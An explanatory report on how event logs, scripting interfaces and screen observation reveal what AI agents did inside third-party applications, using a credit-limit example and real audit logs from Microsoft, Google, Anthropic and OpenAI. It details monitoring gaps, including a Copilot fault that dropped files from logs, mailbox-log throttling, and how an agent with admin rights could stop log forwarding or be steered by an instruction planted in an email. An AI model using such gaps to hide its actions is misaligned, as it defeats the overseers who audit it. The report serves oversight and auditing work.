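# What software applications reveal about the actions of automated agents: event logs, scripting interfaces and the screen

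## What does it take to see what an agent did inside an application?

An automated agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software on behalf of a person or an organisation. Most agents today use a language model to choose the actions. Agents do much of their work in third-party applications, meaning software made by someone other than the agent's developer or the party watching the agent, such as customer databases, spreadsheets, email programs and accounting packages. A monitor is a person or another program that tries to establish what the agent did in these applications, either during the work or afterwards.

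Monitors depend on the traces that each application makes available, which vary widely. Many applications keep an event log, a record of the operations that people and programs perform in them. An event log kept for accountability is called an audit log. Many applications also have a scripting interface, a set of commands that another program can use to operate the application or read its data. Web APIs are scripting interfaces that take these commands over the internet. With some applications, a monitor can observe only the display and the keyboard and mouse input.

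Researchers met this problem well before language models. In the 1990s, people who built tutoring programs, macro recorders and software assistants wanted to attach them to commercial applications whose code they could not change, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from their papers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the problem for AI agents, using "visibility" to mean information about who uses the agents, and where, why and how. They assessed identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to increase visibility. They were interested in governance, including how a regulator might trace a financial scam to the company running the agent behind it. Such an inquiry would eventually have to examine what the agent did in particular applications.

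### The parts of a complete record

Suppose an employee asks an agent to raise a customer's credit limit from 10,000 to 15,000 in a customer database and to email the customer a spreadsheet of the new terms. The agent finds the customer's account, changes the figure, saves it, fills in the spreadsheet, attaches it to an email and sends it. Weeks later, the finance department wants to know how the limit became 15,000. For a full answer, it would need seven facts about each action.

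| Part of the record | The change of limit | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | the agent, and which run of it | the same agent and run |
| Person acted for | the employee | the employee |
| Operation | change of credit limit | sending of a message |
| Object | the customer's account, number 4471 | a message to the customer, with the spreadsheet |
| Values before and after | 10,000 and 15,000 | nothing before; the text and file as sent |
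| Outcome | saved, refused, or held for approval | delivered or returned |
| Time | when the database saved the figure | when the message left |

Fidelity is how completely and correctly a record covers these parts. Attribution means establishing which agent or person performed the action and on whose behalf (the top two rows). It can fail at the outset. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's short summary of the 2024 paper, points out that the other side of a transaction may not realise it is dealing with an agent.

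Any of the other parts can be missing too. A list of commands records attempts, so it would include a change to 15,000 even if the database had refused it because the amount exceeded the employee's authority. The old value can also be lost. *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, by Paynter and Witten, describes a program that learned repetitive tasks by watching people use ordinary Macintosh software. The applications reported each action only after it had happened, and by then the program could no longer read any data that the action had overwritten. A monitor with the same limitation would record that the limit is now 15,000, but not whether it was raised or lowered.

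How much to record about the object of an action is a matter of judgement. Zeiliger and Kosbie (1997), in *Automating Tasks for Groups of Users*, considered someone who deletes every email from a certain sender. A record that omitted the senders' names would hide the pattern. They suggested that a recorder might keep each message's header and leave out the body, and accepted that this would rule out conclusions that depended on the body. In the credit-limit example, keeping only the email's header would preserve the customer's address but lose the terms the agent offered.

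The seven parts don't include purpose because the application normally never receives it. To change the limit, the database needs an account, a field and a number. The agent may have sent 15,000 because the employee asked for it, because it misread a request for 12,500, or because it followed a sentence that an attacker had planted in an email. The command and the log entry are the same in all three cases. The difference is in the agent trace, the agent-side record of the instructions, the model's output, and the agent's tool calls and their results. This is why Chan suggests that logs of an agent's memory or reasoning could help explain why it malfunctioned while pursuing a long and complex goal. Some database forms have a box for the reason for a change, and the agent may well fill it in, but a monitor would still have to compare what the agent wrote with the employee's instructions.

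### Who can keep a record

The application is the most direct source on what an agent did inside it, because it performs the operation. When it saves a change, it has the account, the old and new figures, and the result, but it has no information about what the agent does elsewhere. Chan and colleagues contrast providers of tools and services with the deployer, their term for the company that runs an agent for its users and often also develops it. The deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a provider has only the part that concerns its own service. The database company has the change of limit and the mail company has the message, and neither has any reason to connect them.

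Both actions appear in one trace on the agent's side, along with the request that led to them, but that trace may not be kept. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store what the agent receives, to protect users' privacy, and that some providers offer business customers a service without logging. Users can also run a downloadable agent on their own hardware, in which case no deployer has a trace. Even a complete trace contains only what the agent sent and what came back to it. If the database accepted the request and a nightly check later reversed the change, the trace would still end with a success.

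A program that sits between the agent and the application can also make a record by copying what passes through it. *PAT Online* (Ritter, 1997) describes an early arrangement of this kind for a program that taught algebra. A "translator" carried messages between the tutor and the spreadsheet in which the student worked. With slight changes to the translator, the same tutor could follow students in three different spreadsheets, including an ordinary copy of Microsoft Excel. When Ritter moved the tutor to the web, he replaced the spreadsheet with a form, and the server received nothing until the student pressed the submit button. Because the server no longer received the position of the selected cell, he had to put a help button beside every cell. An intermediary can record only what is sent through it, so if the customer database used a form like Ritter's, a program on the connection would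 get the figure 15,000 when the agent saved it, but not any other figures the agent had typed and erased.

The operating system can also keep a record, whether or not the application's maker has provided one. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a system that does this with eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. The paper describes two difficulties. The first is what it calls a semantic gap between the employee's request, which is in ordinary language, and the record, which consists of system calls (a program's requests to open a file, start a process or use the network). Somebody has to judge whether the calls legitimately fulfil the request. The second is volume, since an agent free to use any tool sets off a large and unpredictable stream of these events among all the other activity on the machine. *AgentSight* reduces the stream with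 a filter inside the operating system. System calls alone would show that the agent's process had connected to the database's server and sent some data, which is useful for catching an agent that connects to a server it has no business with but of little help in establishing whose credit limit changed.

How much any of these parties can record depends on the level at which it can access the application. The event log is the most direct source. When the application performs an operation, it writes an entry in its own terms, usually with a user name and a time. However, the application's maker decides which operations to log and how much detail to include.

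A scripting interface gives access to commands and data. If the agent changes the limit through one, the call contains the operation, the account and the new figure, and anyone who can intercept the call can keep a copy. Changes that a person or an agent makes another way do not appear among the calls.

Screen-level mediation means operating or observing an application through its display, keyboard and mouse, without using any commands its maker provides. Besides the screen image, a monitoring system may be able to read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements with their roles, names and values. Applications supply this tree for screen readers and other assistive technology. An agent can work at the screen level even when a scripting interface exists, which Chan and colleagues consider a weakness in any scheme that relies on tool providers to check agents at the API.

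### Observable, inspectable and scriptable

Ritter's tutor had to follow a student closely enough to comment on each step, much as a monitor has to follow an agent. In 1995 he and his colleague Koedinger set out what an application must offer if an outside program is to teach people with it. Cheikes and Gertner, who were building training programs for military software at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, used their definitions in *Software Instrumentation for Intelligent Embedded Training*. An application is observable if it can report every user action to an outside program. It is inspectable if it can answer requests for information about its internal state. It is scriptable if an outside program can make it carry out any of its commands as though the user had invoked them.

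A tutor needs all three properties because it watches the student, checks the state of the work and sometimes demonstrates a step. A monitor uses them differently. If the customer database is observable, the monitor receives a report when the limit changes. If the database is only inspectable, the monitor can read the limit at any time. Reading it before and after the agent's work gives both figures but doesn't show who made the change. Scriptability gives the monitor no information by itself, but it allows the agent to act through commands that the monitor can read, and it provides a way to restore the limit.

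The definitions are strict because they cover every action and every command, and real applications tend to meet them only in part. A database might report changes but not searches. If an agent looked through forty other customers' accounts before finding and changing the right one, the database would then report the change in full but leave out the searches that led to it.

Paynter and Witten arrived at the same three requirements, which they call recordability, examinability and controllability, and they note the match with Ritter and Koedinger's list. Apple also uses the word "recordable" for an application that reports a user's actions as scripting commands. *History of Scripting Terms*, a mailing-list recollection, lists the term among the levels of support that the people behind AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, first defined.

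In *Integrating User Interface Agents with Conventional Applications*, Lieberman (1998), who worked on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, asked an audience at Stanford whether commercial software met these requirements in practice. In most earlier experiments, he observed, researchers had either written both the agent and the application or altered an existing application's code. He wanted to attach an agent to an unmodified commercial application, with as little advance planning by its developer as possible, and asked whether the APIs and scripting languages that applications were beginning to offer would be enough.

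Lieberman tried two ways of finding out what a user had done in an application. ScriptAgent recorded the user's actions as AppleScript commands and generalised from them. According to Paynter and Witten, it handled files in the Finder, the Macintosh file manager. Tatlin had no stream of commands to work from, so it read an application's data at successive moments, compared the states and inferred what the user had done in between. Paynter and Witten describe it looking for similarities between a spreadsheet and a calendar. Tatlin needed permission to examine an application's data, which Lieberman called "examinability".

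For the credit limit, ScriptAgent's method would record a command to set the limit to 15,000. Tatlin's would record 10,000 at one reading and 15,000 at the next, so it captures the old value, which a report after the event leaves out. But if the agent raised the limit to 50,000 by mistake and corrected it before the next reading, the comparison would show only a change from 10,000 to 15,000. Comparing states also doesn't show whether the agent made the change or a colleague of the employee made it in the same minute.

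Lieberman called his experiments preliminary, and both programs worked only with particular applications. But Paynter and Witten's program could work with a recordable application it had never been used with, as soon as the user installed it. They concluded that commercial operating systems could support such a program, "but only just". The answer to Lieberman's question is therefore a qualified yes, because it depends on how well each developer has done an optional piece of work.

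### An interface inside the application, or one around it

Few applications, military or otherwise, had suitable interfaces for outside programs, though Microsoft's office software was among the exceptions. Ritter and Koedinger had assumed that a layer inside the application would provide observation, inspection and scripting. Cheikes and Gertner could not wait for developers to add this support, so they proposed putting the layer outside, by changing the computing environment in which the application runs without modifying the application itself. They built a tool called WOSIT to show that this could work.

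A layer inside the application communicates in the application's own vocabulary. A spreadsheet can report that the user has updated a cell and give its row and column. The customer database can report a change of credit limit on account 4471. Building such a layer takes engineering work beyond what the product itself requires, which companies do only when they have a business reason. The resulting interfaces differ from one maker to the next, so a monitor that watches ten applications has to handle ten vocabularies.

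A layer outside the applications can in principle cover every application in the environment with a single method and produce reports in one consistent form. But it loses each application's vocabulary, because the knowledge behind it exists only inside the application, so the reports describe buttons, menus and text fields. For the credit limit, a report would record roughly that someone entered "15000" in a field labeled "Credit limit", in a window titled "Account 4471", and then pressed a button labeled "Save". A human reader can understand that, mainly because this form has good labels. If the field had a small icon instead of a text label, the report would contain a number and a button press, but would not identify the number as a credit limit.

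The outside layer is also limited to the data on display. It cannot read the database behind the form, as Cheikes and Gertner acknowledge. If the form never showed the old limit, or the agent overwrote it before the monitor read the field, the monitor cannot recover the old value of 10,000. Zeiliger and Kosbie describe drawing programs in which the monitor cannot even tell what a click did, because the same click selects or deselects an object depending on whether it was already selected, and the program does not expose that state.

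Cheikes and Gertner found the generic reports sufficient for their purpose, and they could design exercises in which trainees' actions revealed what the tool would otherwise have missed. Someone monitoring a working agent cannot design its tasks this way. The agent is there to change the credit limit, and it will not take extra steps to make the record clearer unless somebody has instructed it to.

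### From clicks to tasks

"The user pressed Save" and "the credit limit changed" describe events at different levels. A low-level event is a physical input, such as a mouse click at a certain point. A high-level event is an operation in the application's terms. In *A System-Wide Macro Facility Based on Aggregate Events*, Kosbie and Myers asked how a macro recorder, a program that stores a user's actions so that it can repeat them, could determine from a series of mouse movements that the user had dragged a file into the trash. Recording from outside the application loses that meaning. Apple and Hewlett-Packard had addressed this by letting the application interpret the gesture first. Once the application had identified the gesture as a deletion, it sent itself a "Delete-File" event through the operating system, which could record the event before passing it back for execution.

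The credit-limit change looks like this at three levels:

| Level | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse | click at 412, 288; Ctrl+A; the keys 1, 5, 0, 0, 0; click at 640, 512 |
| Elements on the screen | field "Credit limit" set to "15000"; button "Save" pressed |
| The application's operations | credit limit of account 4471 changed from 10,000 to 15,000 |

Only the bottom row contains the old value. The top row doesn't even include the customer, and the same change would have produced different coordinates if the window had been a few centimetres further left.

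Kosbie and Myers observe that recording events at a single level is never enough, however high the level, because people work in nested tasks. Editing a file includes saving it, saving it includes naming it, and naming it includes typing letters into a box. They wanted applications to group events into "aggregate events" and preserve the links between a whole and its parts, so that the history would show the structure of the task. They considered a record that simply lists events from every level in order of time nearly worthless for playback. If a user drew one rectangle in a drawing program, such a list would include the mouse movements, the provisional outlines and the final command. Replaying it would produce three new rectangles, if the program did not crash. A monitor who counted changes in such a list would likewise mistake one change of credit limit for several.

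The links also make it possible to recognize the same action when it is done in different ways. A user can make text bold from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, and the two leave unrelated low-level traces, but both can be linked to the same "Make-Selection-Bold" event. An agent might also change the limit through a scripting interface one day and through the screen the next, so a monitor looking for every change of limit needs the event that both have in common. The low-level events are still useful. Kosbie and Myers mention a geometry teacher who drags a dot along a curve to show its shape. The high-level event contains only the start and the end, but the lesson was about the path. Similarly, a monitor may need the low-level events to detect the 50,000 that the agent typed and corrected before it saved.

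Kosbie and Myers's design was still under development and relied on application developers to do the grouping. Kosbie and Zeiliger later tried to do without the developers. Their initial prototype, for Microsoft Windows, kept a flat history of low-level events, and eight people used it over three months. It found very few repeated sequences, although a human observer could quickly pick out repetitive tasks. The trial was small and concerned repetition, but monitoring involves the same difficulty of recognising when two different strings of clicks perform the same action.

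Zeiliger and Kosbie used a model of each application, written from the outside by an expert user, that specifies how low-level events combine into higher ones. In the model for a word processor, a change of font begins when the font window opens, continues while the user picks a name, style, size or colour, and ends when the user presses OK. If the user presses Cancel, the event counts as abandoned. Cheikes and Gertner used the same idea to combine four events into a single command, OpenFile: the user chooses Open from a menu, a window appears, the user picks a file, and the user presses Open. A model of the customer database could likewise distinguish a saved limit from a cancelled one, whereas a list of keystrokes would contain 15000 in both cases. Somebody has to write the model, though, and revise it when the maker rearranges the screens. Zeiliger and Kosbie deliberately modelled only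 part of each application because a complete model would have taken a lot of difficult work. A model also cannot add information that the screen never showed. It can establish that the agent pressed Save, but not that the database accepted the change, unless a confirmation appears.

None of these methods can group events all the way up to the level of the whole task. The database can group clicks into a change of limit, and the email program can group keystrokes into a sent message. But the employee asked the agent to raise the limit and inform the customer, and neither application has the information to connect the two actions. The agent trace connects them because it contains the employee's original instruction.

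## What do applications' own event logs record, and what do they leave out?

Entries in an event log come from the application's code. For example, a developer who writes the code that saves a new credit limit can add a logging call, which is a line that sends details such as the user's name, the account, and the old and new limits to a logging service. Whenever the code runs, the service adds the time and stores the details as an entry. The company that uses the application can later search the entries in a web console or export them to another system. If nobody has written a logging call for an operation, an agent can perform it without leaving an entry.

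The position of the logging call also matters. If the call comes before the database checks whether the employee may approve 15,000, a refused request leaves the same entry as a successful one. If it comes after the database has saved the figure, the entry is good evidence that the limit changed, but refused attempts leave nothing unless they have a logging call of their own. The entry can include the old limit only if the code reads it before overwriting it. There is usually more than one way to change a limit. The database might accept a new figure from the form on the screen, a scripting interface or an imported spreadsheet, and a logging call behind the form doesn't cover the other two.

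Companies add new types of events to their logs over time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a list of the events in the audit log of its product for large organisations, with the date it added each one. It added most of them in September 2024, but added the events for starting and completing an export of all the organisation's data in July 2025, so an export in spring 2025 would have left neither entry. Microsoft likewise gave customers on its standard auditing plan new logs for email, file storage and chat during 2024. A monitor who compares an agent's work before and after such a change may mistake newly logged actions for new behaviour.

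A search may miss entries that are in the log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Updated to Make Large Searches Easier to Manage* (2026) explains that one common way of searching the audit log of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription office suite, returns at most 50,000 records, in batches of up to 5,000. A busy agent could generate more than that. Completeness also used to be an optional setting. Microsoft's *Change in behavior of the HighCompleteness parameter in the Search-UnifiedAuditLog cmdlet* (2024) announced that every search would use the slower, more complete mode from late January 2025. An empty result from an earlier search is therefore weaker evidence that nothing happened.

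### The same change in a detailed log and a sparse one

Suppose the agent works through the employee's own account and changes the limit at two minutes past two. The entry might look like either of these, depending on the database:

| Field | Detailed log | Sparse log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:02:11 | 6 October 2026, 14:02 |
| User | the employee's account | the employee's account |
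| Operation | credit limit changed | record updated |
| Object | customer account 4471 | customer account 4471 |
| Old value | 10,000 | none |
| New value | 15,000 | none |
| Outcome | saved | none |
| Origin | network address, program and session | none |

The detailed entry contains most of what the finance department wants to know, although it identifies the employee and not the agent. The sparse entry would show only that something about account 4471 changed that afternoon. The new address a colleague entered at three o'clock would produce the same kind of line. The department could still recover the figures by comparing backups from before and after the change, if it has them.

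A single log can include old values for some changes but not for others. In Anthropic's audit log, the entry for a user changing their name has fields for the old and new names, but the entry for renaming a conversation has a field only for the new name. The entry for making a project public or private also gives only the new setting. An investigator who finds old values in some entries therefore can't assume that other entries include them.

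Entries also tend to identify content without including it. Anthropic's exported audit log has identifiers for conversations, but no titles or text. An entry for the agent's email to the customer might contain only the message's identifier and the time. To find out what terms the agent offered, the monitor would have to look up the message in the mailbox, and someone may have deleted it by then.

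Even the sparse entry has an advantage over the agent trace, which can end with a success that the database later reversed. The database's log can also record the reversal, if the developers wrote a logging call for it. The database is the authority on whether the customer's limit is 15,000 and since when.

The agent also usually can't edit the log. In Google Workspace, Google's office suite, even a customer's administrators can't delete log entries or change how long they are kept. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the compliance logs it provides to large customers as immutable and append-only, so the system can add entries but not alter earlier ones. If an attacker's email persuaded the agent to raise the limit, the agent could change the figure back, but doing so would add a second entry and leave the first in place.

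Administrator rights weaken this protection, because an administrator can often stop new records. Some companies copy their Workspace logs to Google Cloud and monitor them there. If an administrator turns off this sharing, new entries stop going to Google Cloud, while existing ones remain for their normal period. An agent with those rights could therefore keep its later actions out of the copy, although it couldn't erase its earlier ones.

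### Reads, delays and retention

The audit logs of widely used products differ in what they cover and how long they last:

| Log | Examples of what it records | Retention | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit log | emails sent, messages opened, files viewed, permission changes | 180 days, or one year with Audit (Premium) | record of opened messages comes with E3 and E5 business licences |
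| Google Workspace logs | activity in Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Gemini | 6 months for most logs | all Workspace customers, though some logs depend on the subscription |
| Claude audit log | sign-ins, uploads, conversations created or deleted | 180 days | Enterprise customers |
| Claude Activity Feed | sign-ins, chats created, uploads, administrative changes | 6 years | Enterprise customers and users of Anthropic's developer platform |
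| ChatGPT compliance logs | conversations, sign-ins, administrative changes, use of the coding agent Codex | 30 days | Enterprise and education customers |

Reads are harder to log than changes, because people and agents read far more than they change. The agent in section 1 that looks through forty other customers' accounts before it finds the right one would leave one entry in a log of changes and at least forty-one in a log of reads. The events on Anthropic's list include uploading, creating, renaming and deleting, but not opening a conversation. Microsoft 365 records many kinds of reading, but the mailbox rules and the Copilot fault described below show that the claim in Texas A&M University's IT documentation that the Microsoft log captures every user action is too strong.

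Google says that entries in most Workspace logs, including those for Gmail and Drive, appear after a couple of minutes. Entries can take up to a couple of hours in the Calendar log and in the token log, which covers access that users have granted to outside programs. The summary reports take days. OpenAI says its compliance logs are delayed by minutes. Events appear within a minute in Anthropic's Activity Feed, which customers can query with their own software, according to the company's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese-language FAQ.

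These delays are short enough for same-day review, and the finance department could reverse a wrong credit limit within minutes of seeing it. But the agent's email to the customer would already have been sent. Because different logs have different delays, a monitor that checks too soon may detect the later of two actions but not the earlier one. Google warns that some entries may arrive later than the stated times and that "in rare cases, events might not be reported", so a missing entry isn't proof that nothing happened.

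How long an application keeps its log determines whether the entries still exist when somebody needs them. In the running example, the finance department asks after a few weeks. If an auditor instead found the 15,000 at the end of the financial year, the Google entries for the early months would be gone. ChatGPT's logs would have expired long before, and OpenAI advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. TurnGate, a company that publishes a list of retention limits, gives 180 days for GitHub, the code-hosting service. For HubSpot, whose products include a customer database, it gives a year, although some reports go back only 90 days.

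An event log covers only what happens after logging is turned on, however long the records are kept. Anthropic keeps Activity Feed records for six years, but they begin on the day the customer turns on the Compliance API, the scripting interface that supplies the feed. If a company turns it on after an incident, the feed will have no record of that incident.

Many of these differences depend on the licence. Under Audit (Premium), Microsoft keeps email, file and sign-in records for a year, and customers can export log data at about twice the standard rate. The Texas A&M documentation lists ten years as the longest retention period available on that plan. TurnGate lists GitHub's log as requiring the Enterprise plan. Two companies that use the same application and agent may therefore have very different evidence. A later section discusses the commercial reasons for this.

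### What a mailbox log loses

To tell whether an instruction planted in an email led the agent to raise the limit, a monitor would have to know which messages the agent opened beforehand. Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, has an event for this, MailItemsAccessed. Microsoft designed the event for investigating break-ins and describes its rules in unusual detail in *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*.

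The event distinguishes two kinds of access. A "bind" is access to an individual message, and the record contains that message's identifier. A "sync" is a bulk download by the desktop version of Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Because syncs involve so many messages, Exchange Online records only the folder. Microsoft therefore tells investigators to assume that an intruder who synced a folder obtained everything in it. Someone can read the downloaded messages without contacting the server, so Exchange Online doesn't record that reading.

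This affects agents that work at the screen level. Suppose the agent operates Outlook on the employee's computer and reads messages that Outlook has already downloaded. The log would contain the same folder syncs as before the employee had an agent. It wouldn't show that the agent opened any messages.

Records of binds also lose some detail. Exchange Online combines all the binds within two minutes into one record, with a count and a list of message identifiers. If the agent opened the attacker's message and changed the limit a minute later, the times in the two logs might not show which happened first. Exchange Online also drops repeated binds to the same message within an hour, unless some detail of the access changes, such as the network address, program or session. A monitor therefore can't use the record to count how often the agent went back to a message. A bind also doesn't establish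 that anyone read the message, because Exchange Online records the access with or without any sign of reading.

According to Microsoft's page in June 2024, if a mailbox generated more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped recording binds for the next 24 hours but continued to record syncs and other mailbox events. A property called IsThrottled marked where recording stopped, and Microsoft told investigators who found it to assume that the intruder had obtained all the mail in the mailbox. Microsoft said fewer than 1% of mailboxes reached the limit.

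The limit of 1,000 on Microsoft's page applies to records, and one record can cover many messages. Elastic's *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed*, a rule that security teams use to detect unusual access, instead describes the limit as 1,000 mailbox items. A day has 720 two-minute intervals, so a single session that read mail around the clock would produce only about 720 records. Several sessions together could pass 1,000, because Exchange Online writes separate records for each session. Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* reports that keeping several email programs signed in increased the number of binds in the writer's own mailbox. An agent that opened a new session for every small task could also increase the number. Microsoft's figure of 1% would be a poor guide to mailboxes in which agents do much of the reading.

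The limit may no longer apply. Elastic's rule still described it in December 2025, but by April 2026 Microsoft had removed the passage about it from the page and kept the rules on syncs, two-minute grouping and repeats. Microsoft may have lifted the limit or only stopped describing it, so the IsThrottled property is still worth checking when a busy mailbox's log has a gap.

Microsoft's rules make sense for break-ins. A hospital that has lost control of an email account needs to know which patients' data it can rule out as exposed, and it is safer to overestimate the exposure than to underestimate it. Someone monitoring an agent needs to know whether it read the one message with the planted instruction, and being told that it may have read anything in the inbox doesn't help with that.

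### A file that Copilot used without an entry

Exchange Online's logging loses detail by design, but a gap that Zack Korman found in the audit log in July 2025 came from a fault in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software. He described it in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by Pistachio, the security-training company where he was developing a product that used the log.

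When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, Copilot opens the file on the employee's behalf, and the audit log should contain a CopilotInteraction entry that identifies the file. Korman asked for a summary and told Copilot not to provide a link to the file. Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not show that it had used the file. He reports that this worked with any file, including files that Copilot had not opened before. He found the problem by accident while using Copilot to generate log entries for a test, which suggests that other customers could have lost entries the same way.

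Korman doesn't explain the cause, but the effect of his request suggests that Copilot took the file names for the log from the links in its answer rather than from the step where it read the files. If so, the logging call was in the wrong place. The employee couldn't edit the log but could keep a file out of it by phrasing a request in a certain way.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name, whereas Korman called the log empty. The difference matters to an investigator because an entry without a file name still shows that the employee used Copilot at that time.

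Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. By his account, Microsoft listed his report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. On 2 August the company told him a full fix would follow on 17 August. Because Microsoft classified the fault as "important" but not "critical", it declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later added that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same fault a year earlier. This account is Korman's alone, and he objected strongly to Microsoft's decision.

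An independent test reported in the Office 365 for IT Pros article supports Microsoft's fix. After the fix was released, the tester asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included details of the files Copilot had consulted. The tester also found a separate compliance record in his mailbox, which listed the files and contained the text of the exchange in encoded form. This compliance record is closer to an agent trace than to an event log, and an investigator can compare it with the audit entry.

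The test shows that new entries include the files, but not whether older entries do. Korman warned organisations that had used Copilot before 18 August 2025 that their logs might well be incomplete. A customer who never heard about the fault would have no reason to doubt its logs.

### What agent products leave out of their customers' records

Companies that sell agents also give business customers records of what the agents do. Some are ordinary event logs, such as Anthropic's Activity Feed, which records that someone created a chat but not what they wrote in it. Others are agent traces, which could connect the credit limit change with the email to the customer, but only if the business's export includes the agent's session.

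At the end of March 2026, Anthropic's help page stated that activity in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. The page told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve transcripts of sessions in Cowork and the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the change to 11 August.

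According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, in November 2026 the session endpoints of the Compliance API still did not return Claude Code sessions that ran in the cloud, used a developer's API key, or ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. They also left out sessions on a user's computer for which the customer had a zero-data-retention arrangement. An employee could therefore use Claude Code in two ways on the same day, and the API would return a transcript for only one of them.

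The transcripts also have limits. For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic makes them from the requests that reach its servers. They contain the user's instructions and Claude's replies, but nothing that happened on the computer unless the agent's program sent it to Anthropic. They omit the model's reasoning and replace images with a placeholder. If the agent changed the credit limit by looking at screenshots and clicking, the transcript could contain the click but not the picture of the form. By default, Anthropic also cuts off each tool input and text result after 10,000 bytes. Reviewers can ask for about a hundred times as much, which they would need if the agent had searched a long list of customers.

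Anthropic labels a message in a transcript "not_captured" both when it has no content for the message and when its data-handling policies prevent it from releasing the content. A reviewer can't tell from the label whether a record exists. Anthropic also marks earlier answers that the user's program supplied and that it could not match to its own records. This keeps a reviewer from mistaking an invented conversation history for something the model wrote.

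Claude Tag lets users start an agent by mentioning it in Slack, the workplace chat service. If someone deletes a Slack channel, Anthropic deletes the transcripts of the sessions started there, and the Compliance API can't recover them. Anyone allowed to delete the channel can therefore remove the record of what the agent did there, unless the company has already exported it.

Customers can also have Cowork send events to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. These events include tool calls, file access and human approvals. Anthropic sends nothing until an administrator configures a destination, and it still stated on its help page in November 2026 that the stream does not replace audit logging for compliance.

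Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically for customers who have enabled auditing. It charges by use to record activity in other companies' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days. Google logs user and agent activity in Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. In July 2026, Google listed a delay of a couple of minutes and a retention period of six months for both this log and the log of its Gemini assistant.

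OpenAI added logs for Codex in December 2025. Enkrypt AI, a security company whose product reads OpenAI's compliance logs, reports that they also include custom agents, the queries ChatGPT sends to connected applications, and the results. It says the logs omit applications that a customer's developers build on OpenAI's API.

The gap is larger for OpenAI's browser, Atlas, which has an agent mode that can carry out tasks on websites. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that the browser produced no Compliance API logs and did not connect to customers' security-monitoring or legal-discovery systems. OpenAI described Atlas as early access for businesses and told them not to use it with regulated or confidential data. If the employee had given Atlas the credit-limit task that month, the company might have found the new limit in the database's log and the message in the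 mail log, but it would have had no compliance log from OpenAI to connect them.

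## Can the application tell an agent from the person it acts for?

The detailed log entry in the previous section has the employee's account in the user field, and it would look the same if the employee had typed 15,000 personally. An application fills in that field from the credentials sent with a request (proof of identity such as a password, cookie or token). Whether the customer database can tell the agent from the employee therefore depends mainly on whose credentials the agent uses.

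### Four kinds of access

| How the agent gets access | Whose name is on the change of limit | What the entry usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's logged-in browser session | the employee's | any sign of the agent |
| A delegated token | the employee's, sometimes with the agent's product beside it | which agent, and which run of it |
| A shared service account | the service account's | the employee |
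| An identity of its own | the agent's | the employee, unless a separate field has it |

An agent built into a browser can work in a session the employee has already opened. When the employee signs in, the database's server sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user. The browser returns the cookie with each later request so that the employee doesn't have to sign in again. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a court filing by an American digital-rights group and four other organisations, explains that Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, stores and sends cookies just as Chrome and Firefox do. Because the agent's requests carry the employee's cookie, the agent doesn't need its own credentials, and the database records the agent's actions as the employee's. AppleScript likewise treats an agent's commands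 as the user's, and security records from a programmer's computer may not separate the programmer from a coding agent.

With a delegated token, the employee approves the agent once, usually on a consent screen, and the agent then sends the token with each request instead of a password. The token represents the employee's permission, so the application generally logs the employee as the user. Microsoft lists such sign-ins as "non-interactive user sign-ins", a category for programs that act on a user's behalf without asking for the password again. The agent's sign-ins would appear there under the employee's name, alongside the background sign-ins of ordinary programs.

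A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If twenty employees give work to an agent that uses one, all the resulting changes appear under the same name. The finance department could see that an automated process raised the limit, but it would need the agent trace to find out who asked. If several agents share the account, the department couldn't identify the agent either.

Giving the agent its own identity fixes that last problem, but the database still doesn't receive the employee's name. The database also checks the agent's authority rather than the employee's. Suppose the employee may approve limits up to 12,000 and the agent may approve up to 50,000. The employee could then get the limit raised to 15,000 by asking the agent, and the log would show an authorised change.

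### A token that identifies both parties

OAuth, the standard behind many consent screens, has an extension that can identify both the agent and the employee in one token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8693. That document, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates the employee, its token identifies only the employee, so the database can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can show the database that it is acting for the employee.

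For the credit limit, a delegated exchange would work like this:

1. The agent starts with a subject token, which identifies the employee, and an actor token, which identifies the agent.
2. It sends both to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It also specifies the application where it will use the new token and the access it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules. The employee's token can include a "may_act" entry that identifies a party with permission to act for the employee.
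4. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token that identifies both parties.
5. The agent sends the new token to the customer database along with the change of limit.

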